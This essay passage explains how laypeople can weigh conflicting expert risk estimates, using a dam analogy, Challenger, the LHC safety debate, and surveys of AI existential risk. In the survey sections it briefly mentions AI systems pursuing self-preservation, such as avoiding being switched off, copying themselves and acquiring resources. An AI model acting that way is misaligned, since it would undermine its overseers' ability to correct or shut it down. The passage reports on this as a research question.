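Prizes don't settle the dispute over AI either. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for the research behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could cause human extinction, but LeCun calls the idea "preposterously ridiculous", according to UnHerd.

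A qualification may also be in a slightly different subject from the one in dispute. An engineer with thirty years' experience of concrete dams may know little about clay ones. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, investigated whether AI researchers have a similar gap in their knowledge. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.)

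Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, before and after reading a short article.

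Most of them knew little about the theory behind the warnings. One of the four safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew this idea fairly well or well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew less were also less worried. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

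Field suggests that some researchers may be sceptical because they don't know the safety literature, rather than because they have read it and disagree. If so, a layperson should give their scepticism less weight. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak (−0.23), so knowing the term accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The cause may also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary, just as people who believe in astrology are probably more likely than average to know its technical terms.

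Field's experiment with the articles gives his suggestion little support. He randomly assigned each respondent one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news story about AI. The respondents' opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the articles had any effect. The articles were only a few pages long, and years of study might have had more effect. AI Impacts' much larger 2023 survey also counts against the suggestion, since the median respondent among those who had thought little about the subject was no less worried.

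The sample has other weaknesses. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's own work. People already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer.

Even so, the survey shows why "AI expert" is too broad a label for a layperson to rely on. The safety researchers knew the arguments about future systems better than their colleagues, but were slightly less familiar with some of the harder ideas in machine learning. The questionnaire also measured something close to what Goldman calls weak expertise, which is knowledge of what people in a field have written and does not guarantee the ability to tell whether their conclusions are true.

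The wording of a question can also change what experts seem to believe. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two statements are compatible, and some respondents must have agreed with both or come close to it. Two newspapers could each report one of these figures accurately and give their readers opposite impressions.

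### Interests and the *Challenger* launch

The argument over *Challenger* was partly about engineering and partly about what people wanted to hear. Thiokol supplied the shuttle's booster rockets, which had rubber seals called O-rings. One of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months before the launch that the seals could fail and kill people. Price recounts what happened the day before the launch, when the forecast was for temperatures below freezing.

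Boisjoly and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous to launch Challenger. Thiokol's managers at first agreed and recommended a delay. A NASA official replied that he was "appalled", and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, and cold seals caused the shuttle to explode the next day.

A layperson on that call could have noticed what each side wanted without understanding rubber. NASA wanted to launch, and Thiokol wanted to please NASA. The engineers gained nothing by objecting and risked annoying both their employer and its customer. We usually have more reason to believe people when they say something against their own interests. For the same reason, the engineers' estimate of about one failure in 100 launches is more credible than the managers' goal of one in 100,000, a figure they would have liked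 to be true.

An expert's interests give us a reason to suspect bias, but we can't infer from them how large it is, and people with an interest in a conclusion are often right about it. In many disputes, both sides have something to gain. Panel Two's members may work for the company that owns the dam, while Panel One's may hope to be hired to repair it. The resident can't tell whether the biases cancel out if she doesn't know how large either one is.

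Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who forecast AI risk have several reasons to exaggerate. Some took up forecasting because they were already worried about AI risk, and in AI safety circles, giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment. They say there are also reasons to underestimate the danger, but they find these less persuasive and leave them aside, because they think whoever proposes to restrict people's freedom should have to justify the estimate. That may be fair in an argument about policy, but a layperson who wants to know how likely the danger is should look for biases in both directions.

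### Track records and rare events

Novices can sometimes check an expert's predictions even when they can't follow the reasoning. In Goldman's example, few people can calculate when an eclipse will occur, but anyone can see whether it happens when predicted. If Panel One had correctly predicted leaks at twenty other dams, the resident would have a good reason to listen to it.

Track records are less helpful when the event is rare. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger* exploded. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the risk of disaster was 1 in 100 per launch, the engineers' figure, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000, the managers' figure. The safe flights were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers'. The explosion was about a thousand times as likely under the engineers' figure, but that evidence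 came too late to save the crew.

Forecasters often measure track records with one of two scores. The Brier score is:

(probability given to the event − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. A perfect score is zero, and worse forecasts get larger negative numbers. Once ten years have passed, the two panels would score as follows:

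| Forecast | Brier, dam stands | Brier, dam collapses | Logarithmic, dam stands | Logarithmic, dam collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel One, 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.105 | −2.30 |
| Panel Two, 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | −0.0001 | −9.21 |

If the dam stands, Panel Two scores better, but only slightly. We would need many such forecasts to tell whether Panel Two is the better forecaster or was just lucky.

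*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* estimates how many with two imaginary forecasters. One always gives the true probability, while the other never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The forecasters then differ on only one event in a hundred, and on those events by less than one percentage point. Averaged over all events, their scores differ by on the order of 0.0001 with the logarithmic score and 0.000001 with the Brier score.

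Luck affects the scores much more than this. Its effect on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so reducing it to about 0.0001 takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts, and reducing it to 0.000001 takes on the order of a trillion.

These numbers are so large partly because the calculation assumes that the two forecasters predict different events. If the forecasters answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99% of them, and most of the luck would cancel out. A similar calculation then gives roughly 100,000 questions with either score, or roughly 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable", because an insurer with records of thousands of similar dams could detect it.

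But their conclusion holds for human extinction from AI, because nobody has a thousand comparable cases in which AI might have killed everyone. The resident has the same problem if her dam is the first of its design. She can judge the panels' general competence from their past predictions, but probably not whether they exaggerate or underestimate small chances of disaster.

### A court that cannot check the physics

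Judges sometimes have to choose between experts whose arguments they can't understand. Before the Large Hadron Collider began operating, a few people feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, and some of them sued to stop it. The courts dismissed the cases on grounds such as jurisdiction. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) considers how a judge could have decided whether the fear was justified.

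An American court can halt an activity before a full trial if there are "serious questions" to be tried and the balance of hardship clearly favours the person suing. The second condition is easy to meet when the alleged harm is the end of the world. But to decide whether the questions are serious, the judge has to know whether the physicists at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, are right that the collider is safe. The hearing can take place within ten days, and one of CERN's own physicists seemed to doubt that even well-educated physicists from other fields could follow the main safety paper.

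American courts have rules for excluding unreliable expert testimony, but Johnson thinks they fail here. A court may ask whether anyone can test the theory, but the only way to test the critics' theory is to run the collider. It may ask whether other scientists have reviewed the work, but they had reviewed the papers on both sides. It may also ask whether most scientists in the field accept the theory. Most accepted CERN's, but the lawsuit alleges that this community has misjudged the danger.

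Johnson therefore proposes that the judge examine the people and the process instead of the physics. He suggests four questions:

1. Does the assurance of safety rely on a theory that is new or changing quickly?
2. Could the work contain ordinary mistakes, such as bad data or faulty calculations?
3. Could group loyalty or wishful thinking have led honest scientists to overlook a danger?
4. Do the people who assessed the danger have a stake in the answer?

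On the first question, he notes that the reasons for thinking the collider safe kept changing. In 1999, physicists said that no foreseeable collider would be powerful enough to make a black hole. By 2001, others had shown that the new collider might be powerful enough if space has extra dimensions. The next argument was that any black hole would evaporate, but a leading theorist questioned this in 2004, and CERN stopped relying on it. In 2008, CERN turned to a new argument, based partly on the survival of certain dense stars.

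On the second question, Johnson reports that the physicist Adrian Kent found errors in two safety papers about an earlier collider in New York. One had said that a chance of catastrophe below 1 in 5,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", and its authors revised it after Kent objected. The last question was the easiest to answer, because every author of the two main papers on black holes had a connection with CERN. Johnson says there would have been a scandal if a drug company had tested its product this way.

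He thinks a disaster is unlikely but plausible enough to deserve a proper hearing, and he takes no position on whether a judge should have stopped the collider. It has since run for years without harming the Earth, which is reassuring about the machine but doesn't show whether the original reasoning was sound.

The resident could ask all four questions about Panel Two, including whether it has changed its reasons while keeping its conclusion, whether anyone outside the panel has checked its figures, and who paid for the report. But every small, specialised profession is close-knit, and its members nearly always have a stake in its work. If the questions about loyalty and interests raise suspicion about every such profession, she can't use them to decide which ones to distrust.

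A bad assurance of safety is not evidence of danger. If the resident finds that Panel Two's report is worthless, she should return to what she would have believed without it, which is not necessarily Panel One's 10%. She should ask the same questions about Panel One.

Johnson takes the 1 in 5,000 as a level of risk that physicists were "comfortable" accepting, which is a little unfair, because the paper gave it as an upper limit under one set of assumptions. His most useful point is that whether such a limit is low enough is a moral judgment, and physicists have no special authority to make it for everyone else. Similarly, the resident may defer to the engineers about the chance of a collapse without deferring to them about whether the town should accept it.

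All these tests also require some judgment about the subject. To decide whether two panels worked independently, or whether a successful prediction was difficult, the resident needs some of the knowledge she lacks. If she is too confident that she can rate engineers, she makes much the same mistake as a novice who checks their calculations herself. The tests should move her credence, but usually not far. The town could help her more by appointing inspectors who have no stake in the dam and whose past work she can look up.

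### Whether disagreement is itself a warning

If Anyone Builds It's *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, which accompanies a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, treats the lack of consensus among AI scientists as a reason to worry. The argument is roughly this:

1. In a mature technical field, experts don't disagree this much about how a machine works.
2. AI experts do, so their field is immature.
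3. Immaturity is usually reassuring, because people can't build a dangerous machine that they don't understand.
4. AI is an exception, because companies can make it more and more capable without understanding how it works.
5. Therefore, the lack of consensus about AI is worrying.

The third premise fits the physicists of 1933 fairly well. They were still arguing about whether atomic power was possible, and nobody built a bomb until physicists understood much more. The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise, a claim about how companies build AI. The disagreement does not support that premise, so it needs other evidence. The same web page advises readers to judge the two sides' arguments for themselves, but laypeople cannot do that reliably.

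One reply is that almost any belief has some clever supporters. Intelligent people have spent years studying UFOs and concluded that aliens are visiting us. If we treated every disagreement between intelligent people as a warning, we would have to worry about nearly everything.

The strength of a disagreement as evidence depends on how much more often that kind of disagreement arises when the danger is real. Suppose a qualified panel predicts a serious risk of collapse for 60% of unsafe dams and 10% of safe ones. Such a prediction should make a resident's odds of danger six times as high. If she has heard only that one engineer somewhere objects, which happens with 60% of unsafe dams and 50% of safe ones, her odds should rise by a factor of only 1.2.

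The dispute over AI is more serious than the one about UFOs because some of the worried people did the field's founding research. It may still be less informative than a dispute between dam engineers, since people can know how to build AI without knowing what it will do to the world. The more closely someone thinks these two kinds of knowledge are related, the more alarming they should find the disagreement.

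The effect of expert disagreement also depends on what a person believed beforehand. If the resident has always assumed the dam was safe, she should worry more when she learns that the panels disagree. But if she has read only Panel One's report and accepted its 10%, she should worry less when she discovers Panel Two's.

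## Turning disputed estimates into a working probability

Even after testing the panels in these ways, the resident will probably still give some credence to each. To decide about flood insurance, she needs a rule for turning their estimates, 10% and 0.01%, into a single probability she can use.

### Full deference

With a single expert, the rule is simple. The philosopher Haim Gaifman gave full deference a precise form in the 1980s, and he called a set of probabilities that deserves it an expert function. In symbols:

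P(X | the expert's probability for X is p) = p

If the only thing you learn is that the expert gives an event a probability of p, you should give it p too. But suppose an engineer estimated last month that the dam had a 0.01% chance of failing, and this morning the resident saw muddy water running out of its base. She knows something the engineer didn't, so she shouldn't simply adopt his figure.

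But the resident has heard from two experts, and what her credence should be then depends on what each panel knew. Suppose that both panels started from the same estimate and then examined separate, independent evidence. Her odds of a collapse should then be:

combined odds = (Panel One's odds × Panel Two's odds) / starting odds

Panel One's odds are 1 to 9 and Panel Two's are 1 to 9,999. The answer varies enormously with the starting estimate:

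| Both panels started at | She should end at |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 10% |

If both panels started at 10%, only Panel Two's evidence changed its estimate, so the resident should adopt Panel Two's figure. If they started at 0.01%, she should adopt Panel One's. If they started at 50%, both found strong evidence that the dam is safe, and she should be more confident of its safety than either panel. This is why Dawid warned that pooling depends on the information experts share. The resident doesn't know where the panels started or how much their evidence overlapped, so she needs a cruder method.

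The obvious way to combine two panels' estimates is to take the midpoint, but nobody can plan to do that and also defer fully to each panel on its own. Suppose 10% is the highest figure either panel ever gives. If the resident defers fully to Panel One when it gives 10%, the credences she might have after hearing from Panel Two must average 10%. But if she always takes the midpoint, she will be at 10% when Panel Two agrees and below 10% when it doesn't, so the average is below 10% unless the panels always agree. Someone who takes the midpoint therefore defers slightly less than fully to each panel. That seems reasonable, since a person who has read one very alarming report should expect the next to be milder.

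### Equal weight and its main rival

Philosophers have mostly studied disagreement between epistemic peers, people who are equally well informed about a question and equally good at judging it. Adam Elga and David Christensen defend versions of the equal-weight view, according to which you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own.

Christensen imagines two friends working out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have been equally reliable in the past, so Christensen thinks each should become about equally confident in the two answers. The friend who got $43 can't dismiss the other on the ground that $43 is correct, because that is what they disagree about.

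The main rival is the total evidence view of Thomas Kelly, who thinks that what you should believe depends on all your evidence, the bill as well as the two opinions. If one friend added correctly, the numbers on the bill support her answer, and she has better reason to keep it than the friend who made a mistake has to keep his. Kelly also points out that two people who have both reasoned badly don't arrive at a reasonable belief just by averaging their opinions.

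Kelly may well be right about the engineers. If Panel One's calculation is sound, its members needn't move halfway to Panel Two's figure just because Panel Two got it wrong. But this doesn't help the resident, who can't follow either calculation. Almost all her evidence is the two opinions and what she knows about the people who hold them, so in her case the two views lead to nearly the same conclusion. If she has no reason to trust one panel more, she should trust them equally.

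The friends at the restaurant should be about 50% confident in $43 and 50% confident in $45. They shouldn't conclude that they owe $44, an answer neither of them got. To do something similar with probabilities, the resident has to choose a pooling rule, because equal trust alone doesn't give her a number.

### Two averages for one dam

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average:

(0.1 + 0.0001) / 2 = 0.05005, or about 5%

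The other common rule averages the log odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that:

| | Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel One | 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| Panel Two | 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −9.21 |
| Average of the log odds | 0.33% | 1 to 300 | −5.70 |

The pooled odds of 1 to 300 are about 33 times lower than Panel One's and 33 times higher than Panel Two's. The expected loss from a collapse is about $500 million using the arithmetic mean and about $33 million when averaging the log odds, a fifteenfold difference.

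The arithmetic mean is appropriate when one of the panels is right and the resident doesn't know which. Suppose the panels disagree about whether the builders used a clay that washes away. The chance of a collapse is 10% if they did and 0.01% if they didn't. She thinks the two are equally likely, so her overall probability is about 5%. If a thousand such dams were built, half of them with the bad clay, about 50 would collapse, whereas averaging the log odds would predict about three.

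Averaging log odds fits better when the panels are like two imprecise instruments measuring the same thing, each as likely to put the odds too high by some factor as too low by the same factor. The best guess is then midway between their log odds. This may be true of two engineers who use the same method but make rough guesses about dozens of small matters, such as how fast the concrete is ageing.

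Someone who adopts 0.33% can't also think that each panel has a 50% chance of being right. If one of them is right, 0.33% is the correct figure only for someone who thinks there is about a 3% chance that it's Panel One. The resident may have good reasons to trust Panel One that little, but she shouldn't do so by accident through her choice of formula.

### When each average misleads

The arithmetic mean can give one extreme opinion too much influence. If a hundred engineers put the chance of collapse at 0.01% and one crank puts it at 99%, the mean is about 1%, almost all of it due to the crank. Averaging the log odds gives about 0.011%. The main problem is weighting everyone equally, since hardly anyone thinks the crank is as likely to be right as each of the engineers. But in a large survey, nobody knows which respondents are cranks and should get less weight.

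Averaging log odds has the opposite weakness. The log odds of zero are minus infinity, so a single estimate of zero makes the average probability zero, whatever the other estimates are. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, a quarter of the researchers gave zero to an "extremely bad" outcome from AI. Analysts can replace the zeros with a tiny number, but the result then depends heavily on the number they choose. If Panel Two had said one in a billion rather than 0.01%, the log-odds average would have fallen from 0.33% to about 0.001%, while the arithmetic mean would have stayed at 5%.

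One attraction of averaging log odds is that the resident can apply new evidence before or after averaging and get the same result. Suppose inspectors find a kind of crack that appears in 50% of dams that will collapse and 5% of dams that won't. Panel One's estimate should rise to 53% and Panel Two's to 0.1%. Averaging their new log odds gives a probability of 3.2%, the same as applying the evidence to the resident's earlier 0.33%. With the arithmetic mean, the order seems to matter. Averaging the panels' new estimates gives 26%, but applying the evidence to her earlier 5% gives 35%.

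The discrepancy arises if she keeps trusting the panels equally after the crack is found. The crack is also evidence about the panels, because the chance of finding it was 9.5% on Panel One's view and only 5% on Panel Two's. Her confidence in Panel One should therefore rise from 50% to about 65%, and an average with those weights gives 35%.

For the original dam, the arithmetic mean seems the better starting point. When two qualified panels differ by a factor of a thousand, they have probably made different assumptions about something important rather than small errors that happened to point in opposite directions. But she needn't weight them equally. If the evidence about their interests and track records leaves her three times as confident in Panel Two, her estimate should be about 2.5%.

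### The chance that an argument is flawed

So far the resident has taken each panel's figure as the probability she should have if that panel is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that readers of a risk assessment should also allow for a hidden mistake in it. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the expert's argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

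The expert's figure is only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. To find P(X), the overall chance of catastrophe, we also need the chance that the argument is flawed and the chance of catastrophe if so.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, we put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The flawed case contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, and the sound case contributes about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Checking the argument is therefore far more useful than refining the report's estimate from one in a billion to two in a billion.

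Ord and colleagues consider the objection that additional uncertainty could lower the probability as easily as raise it. They reply that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. Similarly, when an estimate is extremely high, almost any alternative is lower. If an engineer is 99.9% sure that the dam will collapse, but there is a 10% chance that his argument is flawed and a 1% chance of collapse if it is, the resident should be only about 90% sure. The same correction applies to a seemingly conclusive argument that superintelligence would kill everyone.

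Moderate estimates hardly change. Suppose the resident gives each panel's argument a 10% chance of being flawed, and would put the chance of collapse at 1% if she had to throw a report away:

| | Reported | After allowing for flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Panel One | 10% | 9.1% |
| Panel Two | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Arithmetic mean | 5% | 4.6% |
| Average of log odds | 0.33% | 1.0% |

Panel One's high estimate falls slightly, and Panel Two's low estimate becomes eleven times as large. The two averages now differ by a factor of less than five, so the choice of pooling rule matters much less. Much of the earlier fifteenfold gap came from accepting Panel Two's 0.01% without adjustment.

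The formula depends most on the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is also the number we know least about. In the one-in-a-billion example, if that chance were also one in a billion, the possibility of a mistake would make no difference. Ord and colleagues address this problem with the example of dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, and that holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. So a possible mistake in a safety argument is a reason to worry only if we have some idea of how the harm could happen.

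### How often careful people are wrong

Ord and colleagues divide possible mistakes into those in the theory, in the model that applies it to a particular case, and in the calculation. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate was far too low because physical theory did not yet include radioactivity. In 1954, the designers of an American nuclear bomb predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because, although they understood the physics, they had left one reaction out of their model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

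These are memorable failures, so they don't show how common mistakes are. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has reliable statistics on how often risk assessments contain mistakes, so they look at other fields. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers. According to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on the arithmetic. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

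This suggests that 1 in 1,000 is too low an estimate of the chance that the experts made some mistake. But most of the errors in the *Nature* and *British Medical Journal* sample came from rounding or copying, and such errors rarely reverse a conclusion. If we define flaws more broadly, we will find more of them, but each will be less likely to conceal a catastrophe. Anyone who uses 11% as the chance of a flaw should therefore also use a much lower chance of disaster given a flaw.

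Experiments published in 1977 give more direct evidence of overconfidence. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions and had them give the odds that their answers were right. People who gave very long odds were wrong far more often than those odds allowed. Some tiny probabilities can still be justified. A lottery company can put a ticket's chance of winning at one in ten million because it knows exactly how the draw works, but a panel that gives the first dam of a new design a one-in-a-million chance of collapse has no comparable knowledge of the dam.

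### The formula and the Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues tested their approach on the particle colliders. Physicists had argued that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, many of them far more energetic, without destroying the Moon or the stars we can see. For the earlier collider in New York, they used one version of this argument to estimate that the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. That version had about thirty steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the physicists had calculated.

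In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. They corrected for this by using the date the Earth formed and found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the argument's conclusion still held.

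Ord and colleagues asked how small the chance of disaster from the Large Hadron Collider would have to be to be acceptable. A disaster would kill the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the safety argument is seriously flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw, must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it "overly bold" to assume this without a substantive argument, and concluded that CERN's latest safety report should not be the final safety assessment.

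That argument may be easier to supply than Ord and colleagues suggest. If the main safety argument failed, a disaster would still require the collider to create black holes, the black holes to be stable, and at least one to grow fast enough to matter. If each had a 10% chance given the ones before it, the chance of disaster would be 0.1%, which is below their limit. Physicists would probably put these chances much lower. Still, someone has to make this argument and let others check it, as Ord and colleagues asked.

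They also praise part of CERN's case. Its 2008 paper on black holes first argued that they would evaporate. It then argued that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have been trapped in the Earth long ago. Finally, it argued that stable black holes with no charge would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument still applies if the one before it fails. Several reasons offered together make the conclusion safer, provided they don't all rely on the same assumption, although Johnson had treated CERN's changing reasons as a warning sign. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

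### The tournament of 2022

Forecasters disagree too widely about AI for any single figure to count as the expert view. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 to find out whether discussion would narrow such disagreement. The 169 participants were 89 experts on various dangers and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. Over four months they worked through four stages of forecasting and debate. The organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

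The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth of that. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, and few people changed their minds even though they were paid to persuade each other.

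If we treat the two medians as two experts' estimates, the choice of pooling rule hardly matters. The arithmetic mean is 1.7%, and averaging the log odds gives 1.1%. The eightfold gap between the medians is small compared with the thousandfold gap between the dam panels. But individual forecasts differ much more than the medians do, as the quartiles that Narayanan and Kapoor cite from the same tournament show.

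On the equal-weight view, participants who regarded each other as peers should have moved closer together, but they may not have seen each other that way. An AI expert could say that superforecasters knew too little about AI, and a superforecaster could say that people who choose to study a danger tend to exaggerate it. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, treated both explanations as possible. He also warned that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", so both groups' numbers might be too high or too low.

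The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group, all of them experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Karger says they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question and came to understand each other's arguments, but converged very little. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They expected the most informative single question to close only about one percentage point of an initial gap of about 25.

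One such question was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance, so they could be open to evidence in principle and still not expect to see it.

The two sides agreed more than their forecasts for 2100 suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by then. For a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in human population and wellbeing, the concerned group gave a probability of 40% and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous, so a layperson who quotes the sceptics' 0.12% should say that it is a forecast for 2100.

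### Newer surveys

The tournament closed before the release of ChatGPT, and researchers have since asked similar questions several times. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, but the mean rose much less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records a mean of 16.2% for the earlier survey, and Portfolio reports 18.3% for the later one. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. The median barely reached 10% in the later survey, since only 51% of respondents gave an estimate of 10% or more.

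The researchers still disagree widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers put the probability at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between May and June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows how much these answers depend on the speed of progress. The median expert's figure for 2100 is 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if it can match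 or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by then.

The superforecasters thought a smaller disaster was more likely than the experts did. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 a single event caused by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while the experts gave 62%. They have also come to expect faster progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. It would therefore be out of date to say that superforecasters simply doubt AI will improve. They may still disagree with the experts about extinction, since someone can expect many serious accidents and still think humanity would survive them all.

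In September 2026 the institute also began to publish forecasts by AI models. The median forecast of four leading models was a 6% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, three times the human experts' figure. Their forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. One AI model had recently matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test, but for models, as for people, a good score is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters. The four models' forecasts are also far from independent, because developers trained the models on much of the same text.

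These numbers are hard to compare because the questions differ:

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 5% |
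| Four AI models, 2026 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 12.3% |

We would expect higher answers to AI Impacts' question because it has no deadline and includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control. The panel's question includes disasters that most people would survive. Lowering the threshold for catastrophe changes the answers even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted events such as a million deaths or a $100 billion loss as catastrophic, and its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030.

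The newer surveys show that researchers still differ by a factor of 25 or more and that the typical expert still puts the risk at a few per cent, so they don't show that the gap of 2022 has closed. Narayanan and Kapoor reposted their essay in 2026 as Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and they say in a new introduction that today's estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. Pooling the estimates can't fix this, because the average would still rest on guesses, but a layperson still needs some probability to work with.

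To get a single number, she first has to decide which event she means and by what date. Suppose she chooses human extinction from AI by 2100 and uses the tournament's medians, which are old but cover that event and date. Their weighted arithmetic mean will be above 1% unless she gives the superforecasters more than about three quarters of the weight.

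## How small a probability may be ignored

Once the resident has a probability she can use, she still has to decide whether it is high enough to act on. Most people would leave home without an umbrella if the chance of rain were 1%, but they would refuse a flight with a 1% chance of crashing. Her decision also depends on how burdensome a precaution is and how much harm it might prevent.

### The break-even probability

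Let p be the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause. A precaution costs C and removes a share r of the risk. The expected loss is pL without the precaution and (1 − r)pL with it, so the precaution saves rpL on average. It is worth its cost if rpL is greater than C, which means that:

p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Suppose a $1 million repair would halve the risk that the dam collapses. The break-even probability is then $1 million / (0.5 × $10 billion), or 1 in 5,000. A $100,000 repair that also halved the risk would break even at 1 in 50,000. Emptying the reservoir would remove the risk entirely but cost $500 million.

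| Precaution | Break-even probability | Worth it at Panel One's 10%? | Worth it at Panel Two's 0.01%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 repair | 1 in 50,000 | Yes | Yes |
| $1 million repair | 1 in 5,000 | Yes | No |
| Emptying the reservoir | 1 in 20 | Yes | No |

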